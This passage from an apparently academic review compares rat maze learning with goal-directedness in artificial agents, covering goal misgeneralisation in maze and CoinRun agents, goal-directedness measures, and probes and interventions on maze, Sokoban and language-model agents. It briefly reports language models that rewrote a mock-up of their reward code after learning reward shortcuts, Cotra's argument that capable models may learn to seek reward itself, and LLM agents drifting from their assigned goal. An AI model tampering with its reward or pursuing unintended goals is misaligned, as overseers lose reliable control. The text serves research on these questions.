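The fit is weaker evidence for the model's division between hippocampus and striatum, because Geerts and colleagues state that they assumed a hippocampal part that uses locations and a striatal part that uses directions relative to the body. The model therefore doesn't explain why going to a place should be the choice that depends on the food's value, since anything in these simulations that responds to the food's value also uses locations. The reason Geerts and colleagues suggest is that a room's layout stays the same as the animal moves, which suits long-term predictions, while muscles need commands relative to the body. This is plausible, but the simulations don't test it.

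In one simulation study, agents with better memory for places also did more model-based planning in a decision task that involves no maze. We would expect this, because both abilities depend on the same part of the program. Healthy people show the same relation, and it is much weaker in people with hippocampal damage. The human result is independent evidence that the two abilities share something.

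Quite different mechanisms could probably also fit the cross-maze data. Geerts and colleagues note that a fully model-based system would account for the hippocampal results they simulated, because devaluation changes the reward but not the routes. A habit built by repetition could replace the stored values, since it too grows with training and does not depend on the food's value. Distinguishing a successor representation from a full model would require changing the route, as Tolman's sunburst maze did. A rat that relied on stored predictions might well miss the direct path in that maze, as most rats did, but so might a rat that had only learned to keep to a familiar direction.

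Some results fit the model less easily. Asem and Holland's swimmers first repeated their turn and later switched to going to the place, whereas the model's bias toward less computation favors the opposite change. De Leonibus's mice repeated their turn less often after devaluation when they started from the opposite arm. In the model, devaluation away from the maze can only make turning more likely, because it removes the competing reason to go to the place. Kosaki's objection that these mice had already met the unpleasant food in the maze could reconcile this result with the model. If mice showed the same effect after devaluation entirely outside the maze, the model would need a part that predicts the outcome of a turn, like the learner in the bottom row of the table.

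## Behavioural tests on artificial agents

Geerts and colleagues decided in advance what each part of their simulated rat would store, but nobody decides this for a neural network trained by reward. A training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to increase the reward it receives, and its builders then have to find out what it has learned, as Tolman did with his rats.

### Cheese in the corner

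*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest counterpart of the cross-maze experiment. The agent, drawn as a mouse, sees a picture of a maze, moves through it step by step, and earns a reward only when it reaches a piece of cheese. The researchers trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated mazes, always with the cheese in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

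As in the dual-solution task, two descriptions of the solution worked equally well throughout training. But the walls differed from maze to maze, so no fixed series of turns could have led to the corner. The mouse had kept its skill at finding a way through unfamiliar mazes and used it to reach the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit, in new conditions, of something other than what the designers meant to reward. ("Goal" is looser here than in "goal-directed action", because nobody had tested whether the mouse's behaviour depended on what the corner was worth.)

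The same group found a similar result in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin placed at random in just 2 per cent of levels were much more likely to go for it.

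These were small networks, each trained in about 30 hours on one graphics processor, and the experiments now matter mainly as a demonstration. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the basic result with CoinRun, and reports that the agent learned to find coins anywhere when training spread them over just the rightmost fifth of the level. Training agents not to rely on location was harder in the maze. Langosco's agents did better as the region containing the cheese grew, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large.

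Agents can also misgeneralise when the goal has no fixed location. Langosco's group trained another agent to reach a yellow line placed at random, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same preference for colour over shape in a much simpler five-by-five maze.

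Researchers have also used these games to test remedies. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin after further experience of the test levels, where it received no reward. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) resumes the mouse's training in the corner maze with a reward based on a language model's preferences. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a rebuilt version of that maze.

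### Corner, direction or cheese

The mouse may have learned to go to a location, or it may have learned to head up and to the right, which leads to the same corner in any walled maze. Rats in a fixed cross maze pose the same problem, since heading west always brings them to the west arm. The mouse may also be drawn to both the corner and the cheese, but usually more strongly to the corner.

Langosco and colleagues separated direction from location in CoinRun by making the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back, so this is good evidence that this one was moving right rather than going to the wall. The result resembles the one Hamilton's group got by shifting the pool.

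There is also weak evidence of a mixture. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed a randomly placed coin slightly less often than the researchers estimated an agent would if it could not see the coin. The coin may have attracted them a little. But *CoinRun* suggests that its own standard agent had a small advantage because training had made the agent better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

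Two further tests would help show what the mouse has learned. In one, the experimenter adds passages above and to the right of the old corner, starts the mouse in the new part and leaves out the cheese. In the other, the experimenter keeps the ordinary maze and varies how far the cheese is from the mouse's usual path.

| What the mouse has learned | Start beyond the old corner, no cheese | Cheese near the path, then far from it |
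|---|---|---|
| Go to the old location | Comes back down and to the left | Passes it both times |
| Head up and to the right | Moves further away from the old location | Passes it both times |
| Go to the old location, but also approach cheese | Comes back down and to the left | Takes it when near, passes it when far |

The larger maze might confuse the network, so the experimenter would first have to check that the mouse can still solve mazes of that size. A mouse that goes to any place where two outer walls meet would also head for the new corner. The experimenter would therefore need to remove that corner, as Langosco's group removed the obstacle at the end of CoinRun.

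Even a clear result would not rule out that the mouse seeks cheese and expects to find it in the corner. This reading is less natural because the cheese is visible in the picture, but a network that has always found cheese in one spot has not needed to learn what cheese looks like. So we can't tell by moving the cheese whether the mouse has the wrong goal or a false belief about how to reach the right one.

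### Whether an agent seeks its reward

In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that people are too quick to assume that an agent trained by reward will come to seek reward. In the usual training methods, reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network after it has acted. The adjustment strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If those computations amount to finding the corner and going there, the network need not represent reward at all.

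Turner's claim is close to Thorndike's law of effect, with "computations" in place of "connections". A computation can include a map or a plan, whereas a connection leads only from a situation to a response, so the claim doesn't favour Hull over Tolman. Turner claims only that we can't infer an agent's goal from the reward used to train it.

Langosco and colleagues' agents had two parts, an actor that chooses movements and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood beside the end wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. The actor still ran through the wall, so it was pursuing neither the coin that had earned the reward nor the position its own critic rated most highly.

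One reply to Turner's claim is that some model-based learners pick the action with the most predicted reward, so their target is reward, or their own estimate of it. This limits the claim to agents that are not built to plan this way, although a planner with a mistaken estimate would still pursue the wrong thing.

Another reply comes from Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI. She argued in 2022 that a model capable enough to understand its own training could learn to do whatever earns reward, because this would work even where the reward differs from what the designers intended. Training would then strengthen that aim more than competing aims. An experiment by Denison and colleagues, described in Schulz and Scheuber's *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), gives this some support. Denison's group trained language models on a series of tasks in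 which the models could get reward without doing the task. The models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that computed their reward, at a low but measurable rate.

Turner could accept this result, since the training had rewarded the kind of computation that searches for such shortcuts. His claim is a convincing objection to a lazy inference, but it gives no general reason to think that agents won't seek reward. Whether a particular agent does has to be tested.

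### How well a goal predicts what an agent does

To tell competent pursuit of the wrong thing from plain failure, Langosco and colleagues compared how probable a path would be if an "agent" or a "device" had made it. An agent knows its position and usually moves towards one goal square. A device detects only what kind of square lies ahead and has a fixed tendency to respond to each kind. The calculated probability that an agent had made the path was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start.

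The researchers wrote these paths to check the definition and did not record them from the trained mouse. The device is also an unusually poor S-R learner, because it can't detect its location. A learner that stored the best direction for every location, as the simulated rat of Foster and colleagues did, would take the same paths as the agent.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) developed a more general measure. They count behaviour as directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict it by supposing that the agent is pursuing that goal. They express the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome.

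Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, equally often. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For every level of competence, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving that level. Here the policy is

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β stands for competence. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more and more reliably. They then find the β that best predicts the real mouse, take the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual choices, and subtract the same figure for random guessing.

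If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 80 per cent. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because the score measures only how well the goal predicts the choice.

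The same rule applies to the ambiguity in the corner maze. The table lists the mouse's possible goals as getting the cheese and ending up on the right.

| Behaviour | Where the cheese is | Score for cheese | Score for the right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | Either side, equally often | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes right | Always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes right | Either side, equally often | 0 | 0.69 |

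When the cheese is always on the right, as in training, both goals predict the mouse's behaviour perfectly. Their predictions differ only when the experimenter moves the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score describes behaviour in one set of conditions and can change when the conditions do.

They also tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's choices more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it.

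For the old dispute about rats, the measure's main weakness is that a habit can get the maximum score. A learner that stores a high value for going right, without knowing what is there, scores the maximum of 0.69 for the goal of reaching the right-hand side. The score also depends on which outcomes the experimenter considers. If these include the agent's own actions, every agent that acts without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. A high score means that a goal summarises the behaviour well in the conditions tested, but not that the behaviour would pass a devaluation test.

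### How fully a language model uses its abilities

A clumsy agent can score badly on a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, which is again a different sense from goal-directed action. The measure is

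GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A model with poor abilities can therefore score 1 without doing the task well.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, but the model can only measure it with an instrument whose typical error is a tenth of the height. Measuring again and averaging gives a better estimate. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate thousands of towers, each built from the two blocks that seem tallest when measured with those same errors. This gives the result the model should get if it measures as carefully as it did when it only had to estimate.

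For example, if two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the simulation gives 17 centimetres, and the model's real towers average 16, the model's score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on this task and three others that involved arranging blocks into two towers of similar height. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, but most models fell short, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, more than any block's true height.

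The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. A low score could still reflect poor planning, since a model may know how to measure carefully without realising how much the tower depends on it. Everitt's group checked the written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. All eight models are now old, and the group left out models trained to reason at length because these often invented the environment's replies. The figures are therefore weak evidence about current systems.

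The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers somewhat, and discouragement made them worse. Telling an agent that its answer doesn't matter is a crude kind of devaluation, but a language model may also be imitating how people behave when they are told not to bother, because its training text includes many descriptions of this.

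### Whether there is a goal to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score describes how well the researcher's model fits the system rather than a property of the system itself.

MacDermott's measure gives a mouse in a maze a score of zero when the mouse can't affect the outcome. In one example, the maze contains no cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from a mouse wandering about. In another, the cheese is a black hole that draws the mouse in whichever way it goes, so every choice is equally good. A zero is reasonable in both cases if the score measures evidence, since nothing the mouse does could show what it is after, but it doesn't prove that the mouse has no goal.

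Their argument about detail is more troublesome. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, any food, or something to eat now rather than later. We can always add another condition to the description, and a finite set of observations will fit many descriptions equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the measures treat the agent as acting alone. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

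The best reply is that a researcher's choice of question need not make the answer subjective. "Go west" and "turn right" can describe the same run, and the probe trial distinguishes between them. An experimenter can likewise replace the cheese with bread, or offer the cheese only for later. If two descriptions predict different choices in some test, they are different claims about the mouse, and we can find out which is true. The choice between them is a matter of taste only if they predict the same choices in every possible test. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions. Their criticism does count against any single score for goal-directedness that is given without specifying the goal and the conditions.

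*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows mathematically that we may be unable to predict what an agent will do in new conditions from its past behaviour. This holds even if we already know what the agent is trying to achieve, it always does what it believes is best, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions were correct in training.

In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. In training, B gives a good result for 60 per cent of patients and A for 40 per cent. Two in five patients have a certain kind of blood pressure, which affects the result. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at this level. The researchers describe two sets of beliefs that fit every training observation but lead to opposite choices.

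| What the system believes | Good results with A, once the drug fixes blood pressure | Good results with B, once the drug fixes blood pressure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second possibility | 80% | 40% | A |

The beliefs differ about how patients who did not naturally have that blood pressure would respond if a drug gave it to them, and training never tested this. From the training data, an observer can conclude only that the system takes B's advantage over A to be between −40 and +80 percentage points. This is narrower than the range of −100 to +100 that would apply without data, but it does not rule out either choice.

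If knowing the goal isn't enough to predict the behaviour, then seeing the behaviour in one set of conditions, as with the mouse in the corner, isn't enough to recover the goal, because agents with different goals can behave the same way if their beliefs also differ. Bellot and colleagues also show when an observer can rule out a choice, which is easier if the new conditions were common in training. Their limits apply only to predictions made from past behaviour. An experimenter who can safely create the new conditions can watch what the agent does, so the limits matter most where a trial would be dangerous or impossible. The limits also don't cover an agent that acts from habit, because such an agent need not do what it believes is best.

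### Devaluing an outcome for an artificial agent

A rat tastes the pellet it earns, but many artificial agents never observe their reward. The training program uses the reward to adjust the network, which receives only pictures or text. If an experimenter set the reward to zero without further training, the agent would behave as before. If training continued, the missing reward would weaken the response directly, a problem Adams and Dickinson avoided by withholding the pellets during the test. An experimenter therefore needs an outcome that the agent can observe and whose value can change separately from the response.

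Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment for agents that learn from the results of their own actions, not from a description of what to do. The experimenter trains two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one at length, to earn rewards by giving certain responses to certain cues. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless, either by telling the copies or in a separate phase without announcing it, and tests both copies without feedback.

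Suppose one response earns red tokens and another earns blue ones, and the agent can exchange both for reward. In the separate phase, the experimenter gives the agent free red tokens and lets it discover that it can no longer exchange them for reward. If the agent's responses depend on what they earn, it should stop making the red-token response on the first test and keep making the blue-token one. If both responses weaken, the extra phase may have damaged the network in general. If neither changes, the experimenter should also check whether the agent knows which response earns which token. Comparing the two copies would then show whether long training makes the response less sensitive to the token's value, as it did for Adams's rats.

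A language model may produce the expected result because of its training text, a problem that does not arise with rats. That text includes textbook accounts of overtraining experiments in rats, such as Adams's. If a test resembles these accounts, the model may reproduce the result they describe without having either a goal or a habit of the relevant kind.

Schulz and Scheuber suggest checking this with a "told copy". The experimenter takes the model as it was before training and gives it the whole training history in words. If the told copy also persists after a long history and stops after a short one, reading about the training was enough to produce the pattern. If it doesn't, the training has probably added something, provided that the told copy can use such a description on another task. For changes produced by text in the conversation, they suggest asking unrelated language models to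 predict the result beforehand.

Schulz and Scheuber tried this second check on a published study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower again after reading a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes for a person who had read the same texts. The original result therefore can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a likely continuation of the text, although a correct prediction doesn't prove that the state is absent. Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 published studies, and none of those that used a language model included either check.

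They propose the devaluation experiment but report no results from it. Their audit covers studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states, so it could easily have missed a devaluation test published elsewhere. They cite an experiment in which GPT-3, given a choice task as text, showed signs of planning with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes. The experiment is relevant to whether a language model can act in a goal-directed way, but it did not test whether long training turns the model's actions into habits.

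Other researchers have built agents with both kinds of control. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) describes a simulated agent whose planning draws on movements it has already made habitual, so it may fail to reach a goal that those movements can't achieve. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) gives habits and goals to simulated people in a three-dimensional world. Devaluing an outcome for such agents would mainly check that the designers' mechanism works. Researchers would learn more by testing an agent whose training left open which kind of control it would acquire.

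*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models managed an imaginary investment fund. They were told to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to their main task of reducing emissions. All four models tended to stray further from the main task after a longer profit phase, which looks like the effect of overtraining. But the researchers had changed which goal the models should follow, not the value of an outcome they had learned to earn, and the models' weights stayed the same throughout. Arike and colleagues link the drift to a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the text as it gets longer. Starting a new conversation would remove that influence but not a habit acquired in training.

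Schulz and Scheuber showed that the consequences of a language model's actions can change it in training. In their preprint on learned helplessness, pairs of identical copies of a small model took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. They did not run a told copy, and faster learning doesn't show that the model knew its actions had caused the rewards. To test that, they could make one of the rewards worthless and see whether the model stops working for it.

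## Evidence from inside artificial agents

When the mouse in the corner maze ran past the cheese, its path didn't show whether it was heading for the corner or looking for cheese that it expected to find there. With a neural network, researchers can also record every number it computes between seeing the maze and making a move, change one of those numbers, and run the same maze again with everything else the same. This gives them far more control than a neuroscientist has when injecting lidocaine into a rat's brain.

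Researchers can test whether a network's activity represents the location of a possible goal, and whether changing that representation makes the agent go somewhere else.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read certain information from a network's activity. Suppose they record the activity of the mouse's network in thousands of mazes, along with the cheese's location in each. If a probe trained on these records can locate the cheese in new mazes from the activity alone, the activity contains information about the cheese's location.

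This does not show that the network uses the information. The picture of the maze shows the cheese, so a probe could find it in any network that passes the picture along fairly intact, even if the cheese has no effect on the agent's moves. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe can reveal a correlation between activity and some property, but not whether the property plays a part in the network's output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this to letters that make ripples on a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might work out a word from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represents the word.

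In an intervention, researchers change a network's activity while it runs and see whether its behaviour changes. If moving the represented cheese to the left makes the mouse go left, some later computation must depend on that representation. A probe cannot show this because it only reads the activity.

Probing a network's activity and replacing that activity can give results that disagree in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image-processing networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity for each object changed the answer, even though probes could read little of the count from it. In the last layer, probes could read the count, but replacing the activity no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a model that judged factual statements. Removing the components that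 mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the output much more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe.

Interventions can mislead too. A large change may affect behavior only because it disrupts the network, so researchers need to compare it with an equally large change that should have no particular effect. If an intervention doesn't change the agent's behavior, that is weak evidence that the network ignores the information, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

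### The maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues applied these ideas to one of the networks Langosco's group trained. Turner supervised the project, an early attempt to find a goal inside a trained agent.

A mouse trained with the cheese anywhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, rather than always in the corner, was less single-minded than the one that ignored the cheese. In about 5,200 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. The researchers could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would do so, using three distances in the maze. Cheese that was closer in a straight line attracted the mouse more, even when the number of steps to reach it was the same. An efficient cheese-seeker would consider only the number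 of steps. The mouse seems to have headed for the old location while also approaching cheese that it saw nearby.

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 per cent. The channels therefore affected the mouse's choice largely, but not entirely, through information about the cheese's location.

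In another test, the researchers raised a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

The method worked best for places near the usual route to the top right and less well further away. When the researchers copied in activity from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path to the target, so one very unlikely move lowers the score a lot. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, changing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and changing all 11 gave 0.695. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means that the mouse has only about a 1 per cent chance of making all ten moves correctly. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either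 change, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

Mini and colleagues also computed the difference between the network's activity with the cheese present and with it absent. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the top-right corner attracted the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

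Mini's group calls the 11 channels goal representations. That name may be too strong, because subtracting the cheese difference usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the mouse. The channels may record where the cheese is, while another part of the network makes the mouse approach it. Similarly, if Tolman's hungry person read on a new notice that the bread was in the cellar, he would go there, but only his belief about where the bread is would have changed. The intervention shows that a representation of the cheese's location guides the mouse, but not where the attraction to cheese comes from or whether the mouse would still approach cheese that had lost its value.

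Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. For about 90 per cent of new pairs of objects, a single ranking for each agent correctly predicted which object it would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that headed for places its network represented as similar to the goal, even when there was a shorter path to the goal. When the researchers made a region's representation less similar to the goal's, the agent avoided that region.

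### Plans for pushing boxes

Researchers looked for a destination in the mouse's network, but an agent playing Sokoban also needs a route. It has to push boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban without a built-in planner or a model of the game. "Model-free" describes how the network was built and trained, not how it chooses moves afterwards. The network has a memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move, so it could have learned to use both for planning.

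For every square on the board, the researchers trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, which is good evidence that the network had computed much of this information. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the network first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before starting, its represented plan predicted its later actions better.

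They then used the probes to change the plan. A probe of this kind gives each possible direction a score by multiplying the activity at a square, g, by a set of weights, w. To make the network represent that direction more strongly, the researchers added the weights to the activity:

g′ = g + w

This raises the probe's score for that direction by w·w, which is always positive. If the network uses the same representation, the agent should follow the new plan.

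Bush and colleagues tested this on 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and on another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers marked that route as one the agent would never use and the start of the long route as the way to go. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added random weights of similar size.

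| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random weights varied widely between sets, so disrupting the network was sometimes enough to produce the long route. But the probe weights did better on average in every comparison. The agent still solved the puzzle, which a badly disrupted network would be unlikely to do.

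In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another network of the same design and found the plan without using probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 directly represented future paths. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, marked a square from which the agent or a box would move right. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not explain the difference.

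Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent choose a different next move. Changing the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for a probe. For the agent's own path, changing the channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for a probe. They concluded that the probes had relied partly on channels that were correlated with the plan but did not control the move.

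Researchers also traced how the network builds its plan. Its connections extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. When a path reaches a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it. If two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The network has therefore learned part of a model of where each move leads, although nobody built one in.

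The network's computation differs from the reward used in training. The agent lost 0.1 points for each move, but its path channels do not represent path length. The network tends to choose short paths because they are the first to connect a box to a target, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. This supports Turner's claim that we can't infer what an agent pursues from its training reward, though the difference was harmless in this case.

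Taufeeque's group presents the network as an example of an agent that pursues a learned goal by internal reasoning. The evidence for planning is strong, since the researchers found the plan, changed it, and explained how the network builds it. The evidence about the goal is less complete, because both groups changed the route without changing the importance of the targets. We don't know whether the agent would stop pushing boxes if filling a target no longer brought a reward.

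### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes and interventions. The study used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model whose weights OpenAI has published, so anyone can inspect its activity. The prompt showed the model a text grid with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time.

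The model made a smaller share of optimal moves on harder grids. That share fell from 97.3 to 78.7 per cent as the grids grew from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from 100 per cent on open grids to 66.6 per cent on the most maze-like ones.

The researchers then reflected or rotated each grid, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, and none produced a significant difference in performance across 300 pairs of grids. This is evidence that the model doesn't strongly prefer one direction or part of the grid. We can infer less about learning from this test than from a probe trial with a rat, because the model had never practised a particular turn in these grids.

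In another set of grids, the model had to collect a key and open a door before it could reach the goal, and it succeeded in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still collected it in 17 per cent of runs. In a third set, the model could take either of two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. It collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in matching grids without a key.

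Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it included the rules that keys open doors and that the agent must pick up the key first. Either way, the model did not act only on its instruction to reach the goal in the fewest steps.

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes to identify the contents of each square. The probes read the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it reasoned about its move, and again after it finished reasoning. Before reasoning, a probe with a hidden layer correctly identified up to 75.7 per cent of squares, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe on grids of the same size. The resulting maps were coarse, often showing the agent or goal on several neighbouring squares and representing walls poorly.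 Still, the most likely positions of the agent and goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones. After reasoning, the maps' accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent.

The researchers also found that, on average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves in the real grid were optimal on the map decoded from the model. They take this as evidence that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But overall, the model's moves matched the real grid better than the decoded map. Many moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right in the real grid, so some of the decoded map's errors probably came from the probe. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improved the match, but it also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

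Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once.

| What the probe had to predict | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| The next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | less than before reasoning | 0.1% |

Reasoning made the agent's next move easier to decode but its longer plans harder. The decoded plans were more accurate than random guesses, but that is a low standard. Agents in open grids often repeat a move, so a probe could beat random guessing by learning common sequences of moves without finding a plan. Larger probes did not consistently do better, which makes it less likely that the probe was solving the grid itself, but it could still have learned common sequences.

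Finally, they tried to change the model's move by copying activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, using pairs of grids that called for different moves. Copying a single layer's activity never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the points where the probes had read the maps. Copying every layer at once did change it, but only at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. Copying every layer replaces so much of the computation that it can't show which part represents the goal. The probes therefore found maps and partial plans, but the interventions have not yet shown that the model uses them.

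The model also got its goal from the prompt, not from reward in the maze, so its behaviour can help show whether a language model pursues a goal that someone gives it, but not whether reward teaches an agent to reach a place or to make a movement.

### From a representation to a goal

A language model may not need to keep its goal in one place, because it can look back at the prompt. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found evidence for this in a model that writes code. They gave it lists of small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and looked for a representation of the next task before the model began to write it. They found one in the output of 122 attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier text.

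When the researchers copied this output into a program in another language, the model usually began to carry out the same task with different code. (Another language model judged the results and gave credit for partial solutions.) Macfarlane's rats similarly took the same path when they had to wade instead of swim. The representation specified what to achieve but not how, so it is closer to a goal than a map of the cheese's location is.

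It still wasn't the only thing that controlled the model's behaviour. The model could do most of the tasks when these 122 heads were the only ones in its later layers that could read the description of the next task. But it could also do most of them when the researchers blocked only these heads. Performance fell sharply only when they blocked a larger set of 250. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task and compares it with what it has written so far. If GPT-OSS-20B does something similar, changing one layer would have little effect, because the model could recover the original goal from the prompt.

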